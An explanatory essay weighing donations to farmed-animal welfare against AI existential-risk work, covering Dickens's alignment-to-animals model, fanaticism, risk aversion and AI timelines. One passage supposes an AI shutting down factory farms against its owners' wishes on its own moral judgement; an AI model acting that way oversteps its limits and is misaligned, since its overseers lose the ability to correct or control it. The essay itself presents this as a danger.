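Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, describes more speculative ways humanity could spread animal suffering (Tomasik 2014). Some enthusiasts want to send microbes to lifeless planets and let them evolve. Others imagine virtual worlds for leisure or research, and Tomasik fears that realistic ones would include simulated animals able to feel pain when a predator caught them. He thinks digital life is more likely to spread than biological life.

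Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, makes a broader case in *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022), which lists and scores arguments on both sides. Several of the pessimistic arguments concern power. The beings most able to suffer may be unable to protect themselves, as farmed animals are now, and future technology could create vast numbers of small digital minds in the same position. Someone could also threaten to torture such minds to extort resources from a rival who cared about them.

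Anthis then combined the subjective scores in different ways. About 30% of the results were highly negative, 40% weakly negative and 30% weakly positive, and almost none were highly positive. These percentages show how often the different methods gave each answer, not how likely each answer is to be true, and Anthis warns readers not to put much trust in them.

People who are pessimistic about the future don't necessarily welcome extinction. Tomasik (2015), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, expects space settlement to increase total suffering, but recommends making such a future better if it happens, partly because so many people want to settle space. Cook (2025) quotes the philosopher Roger Crisp, who says only that extinction might be good and that the question deserves far more thought.

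### Reasons to expect a good one

Optimists such as Ord point to the widening of moral concern. The treatment of animals complicates this argument, because more of them live on factory farms than ever, although attitudes towards them may never have been kinder. Browning and Veit reply that population growth and the spread of intensive farming explain the increase, and that conditions would probably be worse if attitudes had not improved. Bans on veal crates, sow stalls and battery cages support their view.

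Anthis doubts that this progress will reach every kind of being. Extending rights to more people often had practical advantages, such as a larger workforce, but chickens and many digital minds would have nothing to offer in return for better treatment.

Cheap substitutes for meat could end factory farming even if nobody came to care more about chickens, because farmers cage hens to save money and few people want the suffering for its own sake. That doesn't show that advanced AI would bring about such substitutes by itself. Browning and Veit are unsure whether things are getting better or worse for animals, since both the share of vegans and the number of intensively farmed animals have been growing.

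Substitutes would not help wild animals, though terraforming may be rare. In a reply to *Wild animal welfare in the far future*, a reader argues that people would find it easier to build artificial habitats in space than to terraform planets, and that these habitats would contain few vertebrates. This is a reasonable guess, but no one should be very confident about how a civilisation will live thousands of years from now.

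### Whether survivors would change course

One argument for preventing extinction is that it is permanent, whereas survivors can correct their mistakes. This appeals even to people who have no idea whether the future will be good, because it seems to let them leave the decision to someone better informed.

An invented example shows what it requires. Suppose that humanity has an even chance of a future worth 100 and one worth −150, so survival is worth −25 on average. Let *q* be the chance that people in the bad future would turn it into the good one. The expected value of survival is then

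0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100*q* − 150(1 − *q*)) = 125*q* − 25

which is positive if *q* is above 20%.

That bar may be harder to meet than it sounds, because *q* applies to the people living in the bad future. If it went badly because they did not care about animals, they are unlikely to fix it. Anthis calls the argument circular because it assumes that humanity will use its options well, which is what pessimists doubt. People today have the power to end factory farming and have not used it.

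Later people might also want to change course but be unable to. Anthis points out that an advanced civilisation would be hard to shut down, especially after it had sent self-replicating probes to other stars. A powerful AI system that kept its original values for ever could make changing course impossible much sooner.

Anthis concedes that a surviving civilisation could develop in many more ways than an extinct one. The reply is also stronger for someone who expects the decisive period to come soon, while people they know and trust still have influence.

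A donor who remains unsure whether the future will be good or bad should value survival less than one who is sure it will be good. If a bad future would be as bad as a good one would be good, and the good one has probability *p*, preventing extinction is worth on average 2*p* − 1 times what it would be if a good future were certain. That is a fifth as much when *p* is 60%, and nothing when the two futures are equally likely.

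In the previous section's million-year example, a dollar spent on existential risk did about 70 times as much good as one spent on hens, using Rethink Priorities' weights. The dollar spent on existential risk would still do more good than the one spent on hens if *p* were 51%, but it would do harm if *p* were 49%. The factor of 70 is therefore of little use to a donor who cannot tell whether *p* is 51% or 49%. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) similarly finds that someone with a strong form of ignorance about the future's net value should consider some global health charities more cost-effective than work on existential risk.

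### What extinction would mean for wild animals

Human extinction would end factory farming, but its effect on wild animals would depend on how it happened. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* distinguishes the loss of humanity from the loss of all life on Earth. If the world contains more suffering than happiness and would stay that way, the end of all life might be an improvement. Losing only humans could make things worse, because no other species is likely to learn how to reduce suffering in nature.

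Humans already affect wild-animal suffering by taking over land. Tomasik (2016), in *Humanity's Net Impact on Wild-Animal Suffering*, concludes that human activity has reduced wild populations on balance, and cites a 45% decline in an index of invertebrate numbers over 40 years. If people died out and animals recovered the land, there would be more wild animals, which could be good or bad.

One argument that most of those lives are bad is that many species produce huge numbers of young, most of which soon starve or get eaten. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1995 that suffering therefore probably exceeds enjoyment in nature, but after researchers corrected an error in his model, it was no longer clear from the model which was greater. Browning and Veit also doubt that suffering dominates.

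Humans prevent some wild animals from existing but also breed farm animals, so even someone sure that wild lives are bad would have to weigh one effect against the other. Tomasik makes a rough comparison by body mass. Among mammals and birds, farming probably causes more suffering than humans prevent in the wild, but including invertebrates may reverse this. Whether humans are now good or bad for animals overall therefore depends on insects, whose experiences are among the hardest to judge.

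### Improving the future instead of securing it

MacAskill's essays offer a middle position between rushing to secure the future and giving up on it. They divide the future's expected value into two parts. *Surviving* is the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe this century that destroys nearly all future value. *Flourishing* is how good the future will be if humanity survives, as a share of the best that people could realistically achieve.

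MacAskill illustrates this with numbers close to his own views, an 80% chance of survival and a future only 10% as good as it could be. Removing every threat to survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of that mediocre future:

0.2 × 10% = 2% of the best achievable value

Making the future as good as possible, without changing the risk, would add

0.8 × 90% = 72%

which is 36 times as much. Raising the future's quality from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk. With a 99% chance of survival and a future 1% as good as it could be, the ratio rises from 36 to about 9,800.

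MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse explain how a civilisation could survive, grow rich and still lose 90% of the future's value. They calculate that value by multiplying several factors, such as how people treat animals and digital minds, how they share out space, and whether they understand what makes a life go well. If a future scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on its treatment of animals, the product is about 0.03. They compare a future with one very low factor to a person who has good friends, money and work but lives with severe depression. In their simple model, five independent factors each take a random value between 0 and 1, so the average factor is 0.5 but the average future is worth about 0.03.

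The result depends heavily on the assumption that the scores should be multiplied. If they were averaged instead, the future with poor treatment of animals would be worth 0.73. *Better Futures* also gives reasons to think that many moral views are demanding in this way, but a donor who thinks great happiness in one part of the world can make up for failures elsewhere should expect a smaller loss.

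*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never produce a future worse than extinction, which matters a great deal for animals. If the fifth factor in the example were −0.5 instead of 0.05, the future would be worth about −0.33, and raising the chance of survival would make things worse. MacAskill says that his essays are mainly about making good futures better, and that he takes the risk of vast suffering seriously. He expects missed opportunities for good to be more common than the creation of bad things.

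The factor of 36 compares solving each problem completely, which no donor can do. By MacAskill's numbers, raising the quality of the future by one percentage point is worth eight times as much as raising the chance of survival by one point. A dollar therefore does more good when spent on survival if it gains more than eight times as many points there. He thinks the strongest argument against his view is that the long-run future is hard to improve, and he claims only that trying to improve it is in the same range of priority as work on survival. His suggestions include giving AI good values and preventing a small group from seizing power, which connect his argument to the concern for animals.

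### Aligning AI to animal welfare

AI that reliably does what people want could still be bad for animals, because people want cheap meat. In March 2026 the EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruists, spent a week debating the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals" (*AGI & Animals Debate Week*). Simon Eckerström Liedholm (2026), a biologist at the research group Wild Animal Initiative, put the chance that the statement is true at about 30%, focusing particularly on wild animals.

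Michael Dickens, who writes about where to donate, built a model to find out whether this is a reason to fund different work. *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* (Dickens 2026) compares general alignment research with efforts to make a superintelligence care about animals. It compares how much progress a dollar makes towards solving each problem, and how much a dollar spent on each improves animal welfare. General alignment can also improve animal welfare if aligned AI turns out to be kind to animals anyway.

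| Input | Dickens's value |
|---|---|
| Chance that researchers solve general alignment | 12% |
| Cost of general alignment, as a multiple of the cost of aligning AI to animals | 3 to 30 |
| Total spending that results from each dollar for animal work, including money it attracts | $1 to $10 |
| Chance that aligned AI is good for animals without special effort | 70% |
| Harm to animals if it is bad for them, as a share of the benefit if it is good | 0.01 to 0.1 |

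Work on animals matters only if researchers solve general alignment and the resulting AI would otherwise be bad for animals. Taking 12 and 4 as rough averages for the two multiples in the table, the first comparison is

12 × 4 × 12% × 30% ≈ 1.7

so a dollar makes about 1.7 times as much progress on animals as on general alignment, with a 90% range of 0.22 to 5.1. For animal welfare alone, the ratio is 2.7, with a range of 0.34 to 7.9. It is higher because general alignment helps animals in only 70% of the cases where it succeeds. If animal work attracts no further money, general alignment comes out 1.5 times better for animals. Dickens calls the choice a close one.

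The 70% comes from another of his posts, *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings* (Dickens, 2026). He gives an 80% chance of a good result for animals if researchers find a deep solution, such as AI that works out what people would value after careful reflection. He gives 50% for current techniques, which he thinks are much less likely to work. Replacing the 70% with Liedholm's 30% would raise the welfare ratio from 2.7 to about 16.

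The severity of the bad outcome matters even more. Dickens assumes that a good future would be designed for flourishing, so a bad one would do at most a tenth as much harm as the good one does good. But he accepts that the ratio of harm to good could reasonably be 100 or more if AI spread wild-animal suffering across space. If the ratio is above about 2.3, general alignment on its own would make animals worse off in expectation, because a 30% chance of the harm would outweigh a 70% chance of the benefit.

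That threshold depends on treating misaligned AI as neither good nor bad for animals. Dickens thinks it would most likely end wild-animal suffering by leaving no wild animals, but could also create far more suffering. The model also sorts futures into only two kinds and treats its inputs as independent, although several of them reflect the same beliefs. Dickens chose the values himself. He would put neither option first, and would rather campaign to stop companies from building superintelligence until they know how to make it safe.

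### What could make this work fail

In a small example of such work, *Alignment Midtraining for Animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) gave a small language model extra training on artificial documents that expressed concern for animals. The model scored 55.7% on a test of how AI treats animal harm, against 44.8% for a similar model trained on documents about urban density. Its responses also showed more compassion towards people, and its scores on safety and general ability did not change significantly.

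A better test score does not guarantee a better future for animals. Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* warns that anyone can download an open model and adapt it to their own values. If such models become good enough for most tasks, persuading a few leading companies to train their AI differently will achieve much less.

*AI and animal welfare* makes the more basic objection that AI companies' neglect of animals is more than an oversight. The companies build systems to do what people want, and most people want cheap meat, so adding kinder values would achieve little unless customers accepted them. Browning and Veit would take this as a reason to change people's values now, before anyone builds them into powerful AI. They add that neglecting animals could also entrench a habit of ignoring digital minds.

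If general alignment research fails, nobody will be able to make AI care about chickens either. If it succeeds, Dickens expects the remaining difficulty to be mostly political, because someone still has to choose the AI's goals.

Making AI protect farmed animals can conflict with making it safe. AI that always lets its owners correct it will probably keep running factory farms if they tell it to. An AI that shut the farms down against its owners' wishes might help billions of animals, but Dickens points out that a system willing to act so drastically on its own moral judgement could cause a catastrophe if its values were even slightly wrong. Animal advocates could avoid that danger by trying to persuade the people who will instruct AI, but many of those people would have to want the farms closed.

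## How much weight to give unlikely or unforeseeable outcomes

Suppose a foundation has $10 million, a thousand times as much as the donor in earlier sections had. If it funds cage-free campaigns, it will almost certainly help tens of millions of hens, averting about 9.1 million DALYs at the earlier central figure of 0.91 DALYs per dollar. If it funds AI safety instead, and each $1 billion removes one basis point of extinction risk, it has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and will almost certainly change nothing.

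Expected value gives a clear answer once the foundation decides how long humanity would last if it avoided catastrophe. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 9.1 trillion years of life is worth as much as the benefit to the hens. A population of eight billion lives that many years in about 1,140 years. If humanity would last another million years, a one-in-a-million chance of saving it is worth nearly 900 times as much as the benefit to the hens.

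### Where expected value leads

The answer stays the same if the chance falls to one in a trillion and the future grows a million times larger. Philosophers call this result fanaticism. Wilkinson (2022) defines it in *In Defense of Fanaticism* as the claim that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some finite prize is so large that having that probability of winning it is better than the certain benefit.

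Wilkinson illustrates the idea with a donor who can spend $2,000 either on bednets, which would save one life for certain, or on research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the very distant future. The research will almost certainly fail, but there is a minute chance that it would allow infinitely many happy lives. The research therefore has the higher expected value, even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

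The risk of AI catastrophe is large enough to take seriously. Even the superforecasters put the chance that AI will all but wipe out humanity by 2100 at 0.38%, and few people would board an aeroplane with that chance of crashing. But one donor can make only a tiny difference to the risk.

Suppose a thousand foundations each have $10 million, and each ignores any chance below one in 100,000. Together they could fund AI safety work with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving everyone, but each foundation's share adds only about one in a million, so none of them contributes. A sensible rule for ignoring small probabilities should not make a joint project worthless just because many funders share the cost.

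This defence does not apply to the 10⁴⁰ future lives in the longtermist calculation. That number depends on a tiny chance of an enormous future, and more donors do not make that future more likely.

### The price of refusing long shots

Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks, though many people would do so on sight. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 99.9%. The next ticket is worth 100 years, and its chance of working is again only 0.1% lower. Each swap looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them the person holds a ticket for an unimaginably long life that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

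Someone who wants to avoid this ending while treating "better than" consistently has to refuse at least one swap. This means holding that, at some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a tiny drop in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas call such theories timid and find that timidity causes other problems.

One example starts with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An alternative offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. That seems much better, and so does each further step that multiplies the larger number by ten and takes one life from the smaller. After 1,000 steps, nobody is saved in the 0.1% case, and a vast number are saved in the 9.9% case. A theory that is timid about saving lives must reject some sequence like this, even though each step gives up at most one life in an unlikely case.

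The most natural explanation for timidity is that value has an upper limit, so extra lives add less and less as total value approaches that limit. But then lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would hardly matter if enough had gone well in remote galaxies long ago.

Wilkinson adds a dilemma for anyone who thinks that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving lives, however many, is never better than saving 1,000 for certain. If they think the same chance could be better than saving one life for certain, then multiplying every number of lives by 1,000 reverses their ranking, even though the two choices differ only in scale. If they think it could not, there must be two probabilities, as close together as anyone likes, where an enormous benefit at the lower probability is no better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

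Wilkinson's last argument starts with someone who cares about the total value of the world but is unsure how much good and bad has already occurred, for example in the ancient Indus Valley. If that uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, a modest sure benefit barely changes the chance that the total will exceed any given level. A long shot at an enormous benefit can then raise that chance more at every level, which makes it the better choice even for someone who would otherwise refuse it. Yet that person knows that years of archaeology would remove the uncertainty, and that they would then refuse the long shot whatever the archaeologists found. Wilkinson thinks this inconsistency is more absurd than fanaticism.

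### The price of accepting them

Beckstead and Thomas find serious problems with accepting long shots too. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A player guided by expected value would therefore give up whatever prize they won to play again, even though the new gamble is no better than the old one. Beckstead and Thomas prove that a similar problem affects every theory that accepts fanaticism, including those that do not use expected value.

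Fanaticism also implies that chances of infinite good should decide where a donor gives. If a tiny chance of an enormous finite prize is better than any sure benefit, a tiny chance of an infinite prize must be at least as attractive. The foundation should then fund hen welfare or AI safety only if one of them offers the best chance of infinite good. Positronium research or a religion that promises eternal life might offer a better chance. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) extends fanaticism to harms, so that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of a far greater disaster is worse. A fanatical donor would also have to worry about remote ways in which a grant might cause such a disaster.

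Intuition is unreliable in these cases. Wilkinson cites evidence that jurors are as likely to convict on a fingerprint match when the chance of a false match is one in 100 as when it is one in a million. This weakens the objection that fanaticism feels wrong, but it equally weakens any confidence that the devil's bargains are good. Every available theory has some odd results, so a donor is not making an obvious mistake by declining to stake everything on 10⁴⁰ lives, or by funding AI safety at odds of one in a million.

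### Three ways to dislike risk

Most donors never face probabilities of one in 10²¹. They do face ordinary gambles, and people who reject expected value for these may have different worries. In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Duffy separates three:

- aversion to the worst states of the world, such as extinction or widespread suffering
- aversion to making no difference or doing harm
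- aversion to acting on unknown probabilities, which economists call ambiguity aversion

Suppose the world will be worth 100 units if civilisation survives and 0 if it does not, and the chance of survival is 90%. A donor can either add 2 units whether or not civilisation survives, or fund a safety project that raises the chance of survival to 92%. Both options add 2 units of expected value.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion gives less weight to the better outcomes. With two possible outcomes, a situation is worth

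worst outcome + *r*(*p*) × (best outcome − worst outcome)

where *p* is the probability of the best outcome and *r* is a function that turns it into a weight. If *r*(*p*) is *p*², the world is worth 0.9² × 100 = 81 before the donor acts. The sure benefit raises this to 83, and the safety project raises it to 0.92² × 100 = 84.64. Someone who fears the worst states of the world therefore prefers the safety project.

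A donor who fears making no difference applies the same weights to the change the donation causes. This donor still values the sure benefit at 2, but values the safety project's 2% chance of changing the outcome by 100 units at 0.02² × 100 = 0.04.

To illustrate the last attitude, suppose the two-point rise is the middle of a range, and the project might raise the chance of survival by five points or lower it by one. A donor who gives the worst estimate three quarters of the weight and the best estimate one quarter would value the project at 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 5 = 0.5 units.

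| Donor's attitude | Sure benefit | Safety project |
|---|---|---|
| Follows expected value | 2 | 2 |
| Fears the worst states of the world | 2 | 3.64 |
| Fears making no difference | 2 | 0.04 |
| Dislikes unknown probabilities | 2 | 0.5 |

If the donor in the last row knew that the rise was exactly two points, they would have no preference between the options. A donor who fears the worst states but also dislikes unknown probabilities would value the project at about 0.97 and choose the sure benefit, because they would also fear that the project might make extinction more likely.

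### How the causes fare

Duffy ran models of this kind on real and hypothetical projects. Two of the hypothetical projects aim to reduce existential risk. The cautious one is fairly likely to have an effect and unlikely to backfire. The risky one has a higher expected value but is less likely to have an effect and more likely to do harm. She tested each with effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years and with effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years.

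The scores below count powers of ten. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of good per $1,000, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between columns, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Project | Expected value | Fears making no difference | Dislikes unknown effects | Fears worst states | Fears worst states and dislikes unknown effects |
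|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, longer effects | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Cautious, longer effects | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Risky, shorter effects | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Cautious, shorter effects | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Bednets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The cautious project with longer effects does at least as well as the hen project in every column except the one for donors who fear making no difference. A donor can reject it without being especially timid. Someone guided by expected value would choose a chance of saving 1,000 people over saving 10 for certain if that chance were above 1%. In Rethink Priorities' model, a donor who requires at least a 3% chance to make that choice would fund none of the existential risk projects.

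When Duffy counted only the next few generations, she again found that projects with a high chance of backfiring were worse than doing nothing at slight levels of this aversion. Projects with a 90% chance of doing good if they had any effect were still better than doing nothing at low and sometimes moderate levels, but most lost their large advantage over bednets.

Cage-free campaigns still rate well when donors are averse to risk, because they will probably help a large number of animals that are very likely to be sentient. Donors who want to avoid the worst states of the world also give the campaigns extra weight, since the suffering of so many hens is one of those states. The campaigns were rated harmful only at the highest setting of one model, which penalises outcomes in proportion to how bad they are. At that setting, the small chance that the campaigns do a lot of harm outweighed the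 good they did in most simulations.

These results depend partly on Duffy's inputs. She put a sentient hen's welfare range between 0.02 and 1 with 90% confidence, which gives little probability to the much lower figures that some neuron counts imply. She also assumed that animal and health projects could do little harm.

Risk aversion can also change the ranking within a cause. A campaign for road safety laws with about a 24% chance of success has roughly the same expected value as bednets, but a modest aversion to the risk of achieving nothing cuts the campaign's value relative to bednets by at least half. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* reports that one kind of risk aversion strengthens the case for helping insects, while two others weaken it. Insects might be suffering in enormous numbers, but they might also feel nothing, in which case money spent on helping them achieves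 nothing.

Fear of making no difference is the hardest of the three attitudes to defend. In the example of the thousand foundations, it would lead each to refuse a project that all of them might want to succeed. *Better difference-making views* adds that it may favour doing nothing, because almost any action can backfire. A grant might cause a tornado through a long chain of accidents. It might be just as likely to prevent a different tornado, but a donor with this attitude gives more weight to the harm of causing one than to the benefit of preventing one.

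In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk on Rethink Priorities' work, Clatterbuck (2024) describes becoming more averse to unknown probabilities. Much of the value of existential risk work comes from chances that might be one in a million or one in a billion, and nobody has the evidence to tell which. A donor troubled by this has a reason to fund research before action.

### Effects that fade

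All these models assume a figure for how long a project's effects last. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks whether anyone can predictably affect the world more than 1,000 years from now. Experts' political predictions are little better than chance when they look more than about five years ahead, and nobody has a set of checkable forecasts that look more than a century ahead.

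Tarsney focuses on projects that try to move the world into a better state and keep it there. Their value depends on how much better that state is, how much they raise its probability, how long it would last, and how long the worse state would have lasted otherwise. A ban on cages can lose value if a later government repeals it, or if the country would have passed it ten years later anyway. Preventing human extinction does well on the last factor because extinction is permanent.

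In simplified form, the expected value of such a project is

*p* × ∫ *v*(*t*) *e*^(−*rt*) d*t*

where the integral runs from now into the unlimited future. Here *p* is the chance that the project succeeds, *v*(*t*) is how much better the world is in year *t* as a result, and *r* is the yearly chance that some later event wipes out the difference. That event could be another catastrophe, or a change that would have brought about the better state without the project.

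Tarsney compares a future in which humanity stays on Earth and stops growing with one in which it settles space and value grows with the cube of time. In the first case *v* is constant and the formula gives *pv* ÷ *r*, so an *r* of 1% a year makes success worth 100 years of the improvement. In the second case *v* is *kt*³, with *k* a constant, and the formula gives 6*pk* ÷ *r*⁴. Making *r* ten times smaller then multiplies the value by 10,000 instead of by 10, so the answer is extremely sensitive to *r*, which nobody can measure.

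Tarsney finds that the case for longtermism looks robust for someone content to maximise expected value, even under empirical assumptions chosen to be unfavourable to it. But on some plausible views of the world, the case depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

For example, suppose a donor is 99% sure that *r* is 1% a year and sees a 1% chance that it is one in a million. If value is constant over time, success is worth 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or about 10,100 years, and 99% of that comes from the less likely rate. If value grows with the cube of time, almost all of the total comes from that rate. Effects that probably fade within a few centuries can therefore still dominate the calculation, but only for a donor willing to act on the small chance that they last much longer.

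### Not knowing which way the effects point

Tarsney assumes that a rational person can give every relevant possibility a precise probability. People who worry about cluelessness doubt this. They think we may have no reasonable basis for judging whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad overall.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes a simple form of the problem from a complex one. In the simple form, driving to the shops may delay a stranger by a few seconds and so change which child the stranger later conceives. That child could become a tyrant or a great doctor, but the driver has no reason to think either is more likely if they go than if they stay at home. These possibilities cancel out, so the driver can ignore them. In the complex form, there are real arguments for expecting good effects and for expecting bad ones, with no good way to weigh them, so the effects may not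 cancel out. For example, saving a child's life might strengthen a country's economy or strain its resources, and might raise or lower the number of children born later.

This worry clearly applies to work on existential risk, but it also applies to bednets and cage-free campaigns. People saved by bednets may eat farmed animals, and changes in farming may affect soil animals, a possibility that led Grilo to doubt whether cage-free campaigns do good overall. A successful campaign could also make people care more about animals, or keep them comfortable eating eggs for longer.

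Suppose the donor's $10,000 averts 9,100 DALYs among hens, while its effects over later centuries could range from averting a million DALYs to causing a million. If the arguments on each side are evenly balanced, 9,100 is still the best estimate. If the donor can't judge whether they are balanced, the total effect could be good or bad, however strong the evidence about cages. Strong evidence about the near term is therefore enough to decide only if the donor has a reason to exclude the later effects.

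Many donors leave out effects they cannot foresee. They then need to do so for every cause. The case for AI safety no longer includes the value of the distant future, but it still includes the lives of people alive now and in the next few generations, so the comparison returns to the break-even points calculated for that period.

Longtermists can answer that extinction is special because its effects would certainly last. That helps answer the worry that effects fade over time, but it does not establish whether extinction's effects would be good or bad, since a bad enough future could be worse than extinction. Clatterbuck therefore suggests that someone who fears the worst outcomes might care more about how humanity survives than about whether it does.

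### When safety work backfires

Even a donor who is sure that survival would be good can fund work that makes it less likely. Clatterbuck suggests that an action's effects are easier to predict when it leaves the surrounding system unchanged. Giving a hospital protective equipment has fairly predictable results, while changing a country's political system does not. A law meant to prevent nuclear war might make it more likely, because governments react to one another's moves.

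This problem is unusually direct in AI safety, because its supporters disagree about what makes the danger worse. Anthropic builds some of the most capable models in the world and argues that safety-minded developers should be among the leaders, while the campaign group PauseAI wants companies to stop building such models. Anthropic's work adds to the danger if racing ahead creates it, but stopping could also add to the danger if less careful developers would take the lead during a pause.

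If a project is as likely to do harm as good, and the two would be equally large, its expected benefit is zero. If the harm could be twice as large as the good, a donor needs to be more than two thirds confident that the project will do good. In Duffy's models, a backfire never does more harm than a success does good. This assumption favours existential risk work, and it may be too generous for a project that speeds up AI.

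Public campaigns carry a different danger. Warning that AI could be powerful enough to destroy humanity may persuade a government to build it before its rivals do. Cage-free campaigns can also provoke farmers and politicians, but a complaint about suffering hens is harder to turn into an argument for more cages.

Clatterbuck ranks some kinds of AI work by how well they suit donors who dislike risk, and stresses that the ranking is speculative. Governance work and testing AI models for dangerous abilities look fairly safe. A pause looks riskier because it might let malicious developers get ahead. Building new abilities for AI agents looks worst, though its expected value could be high. Testing also carries some risk, because a company can wrongly conclude that a model is safe when the tests have failed to find the problem.

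## Whether advanced AI makes work on other causes pointless

The comparisons so far have mostly assumed that children at risk of malaria and hens will go on living in a world much like today's. Some effective altruists now expect AI to change the world so much, and so soon, that work on anything else is wasted.

The claim that advanced AI makes work on other causes pointless is different from the claim that AI work is more valuable. Suppose a grant for hens does 3 units of good and an AI grant does 10. A donor who distrusts AI projects can still do 3 units of good by funding the hen grant. But if AI is about to undercut work on hens, the value of that grant falls towards zero, and it is a poor choice even for someone who knows of no good AI project.

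Researchers at Rethink Priorities examined whether advanced AI makes work on other causes pointless, but not whether AI work is more important than that work. They considered three arguments: that aligned AI will solve the other problems, that misaligned AI will make them irrelevant, and that disruption from AI will make today's plans obsolete. They found none of these strong enough to justify dismissing whole causes.

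### If aligned AI solves the other problems

AI might invent a way to grow meat more cheaply than farms can produce it. Campaigners for cage-free eggs would then be improving an industry that was about to disappear. Rethink Priorities first replied that building the factories for this meat would take years. A reader objected that AI could design an efficient process straight away and newly rich investors could pay for many plants at once, so construction would perhaps take only a couple of years. One of the Rethink Priorities researchers conceded the point.

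Their stronger reply is that law, habit and the meat industry could keep factory farming going even with advanced AI. Many people have been reluctant to eat substitutes, and meat companies will also use AI to cut farming costs and defend their position. AI that does what people want may not treat factory farms as wrong. Government support could also keep farms in business. Lizka and Ben West (2025) point out in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* that the US Department of Agriculture is instructed to buy surplus farm products, which protects farmers' income even when demand is weak.

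Lizka and West nevertheless expect some new technology to replace farmed animals eventually, as tractors replaced oxen. That seems likely if the technology becomes cheap enough compared with farming animals. But even a five-year transition would leave several generations of hens in cages, and a campaign could help them.

Malaria is a better candidate for an AI solution because no industry defends it. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up the search for drugs and vaccines and help health workers diagnose patients, but notes that new medicines will still need clinics, trained staff and supply chains. Drug developers will probably keep favouring diseases that are profitable to treat unless someone pays them to do otherwise. Neglected tropical diseases cause about 12% of the world's ill health and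 receive less than 1% of research spending. The analysis does not cover superintelligence, which might overcome more of these obstacles.

### If misaligned AI makes them irrelevant

The risk that AI kills everyone before a ban on cages has any effect lowers the ban's expected value only in proportion to the probability of that happening. If the probability is 10%, 90% of the value remains. Nuclear war could also wipe out the benefits of most charitable work, and few people conclude that all other work should stop.

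A high risk of AI catastrophe is a good reason to fund AI safety if the money can reduce that risk. AI work then outweighs the alternatives, but they still have value. Near-certainty of disaster can even be a reason to fund other causes. According to one reply in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, someone at least 99% sure that AI will kill everyone might reasonably choose to improve people's lives in the time left.

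### If disruption makes today's plans obsolete

The third argument is that if AI transforms the economy, plans made for the present one may stop working, even without a rescue or a catastrophe. Lizka and West, who mostly think about AI, wrote their review after Anima International asked for advice. They recommend ignoring anything a campaign would achieve after such a transformation, unless there is a specific reason to expect the effects to last. For example, McDonald's might not honour a cage-free pledge once machines had replaced its workers, or might no longer exist.

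Lewis Bollard, who makes grants for farm animal welfare, thought this went too far. He sketched six possible worlds in 2050 and argued that the pledge would still matter in three of them, including one where the economy had changed radically but people still wanted cheap, familiar food. West answered that egg prices rising about 40% had already been enough for companies to feel justified in dropping their pledges. Dickens, who modelled ways of aligning AI to animals, commented that he gave a probability of about 80% to worlds where people were gone, no longer had ordinary bodies, or ate quite different food.

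People have overestimated before how completely a technology would change the world. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that by the end of the century, barring something unforeseeable, humanity would have died out, returned to barbarism or united under one government. None of these happened, and diplomacy and conventional weapons remained important even after the invention of nuclear weapons. One failed prediction is weak evidence about AI, but it is a reason to assign some probability to AI changing the world more slowly and unevenly.

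Some people respond to the uncertainty by saving their money until the world after advanced AI is easier to understand. Rethink Priorities warns that a field that stops working loses its experts and may have nobody left to act later. Uncertainty also affects AI projects, since rules written for today's companies and models could become obsolete as quickly as a cage-free pledge.

### How soon it might happen

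How much any of this reduces the value of other work depends largely on when advanced AI arrives. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, treat this estimate as the biggest reason for moving their forecasts earlier. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human team working without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

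Other forecasts are much later. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if misaligned. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms top experts at 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the cost.

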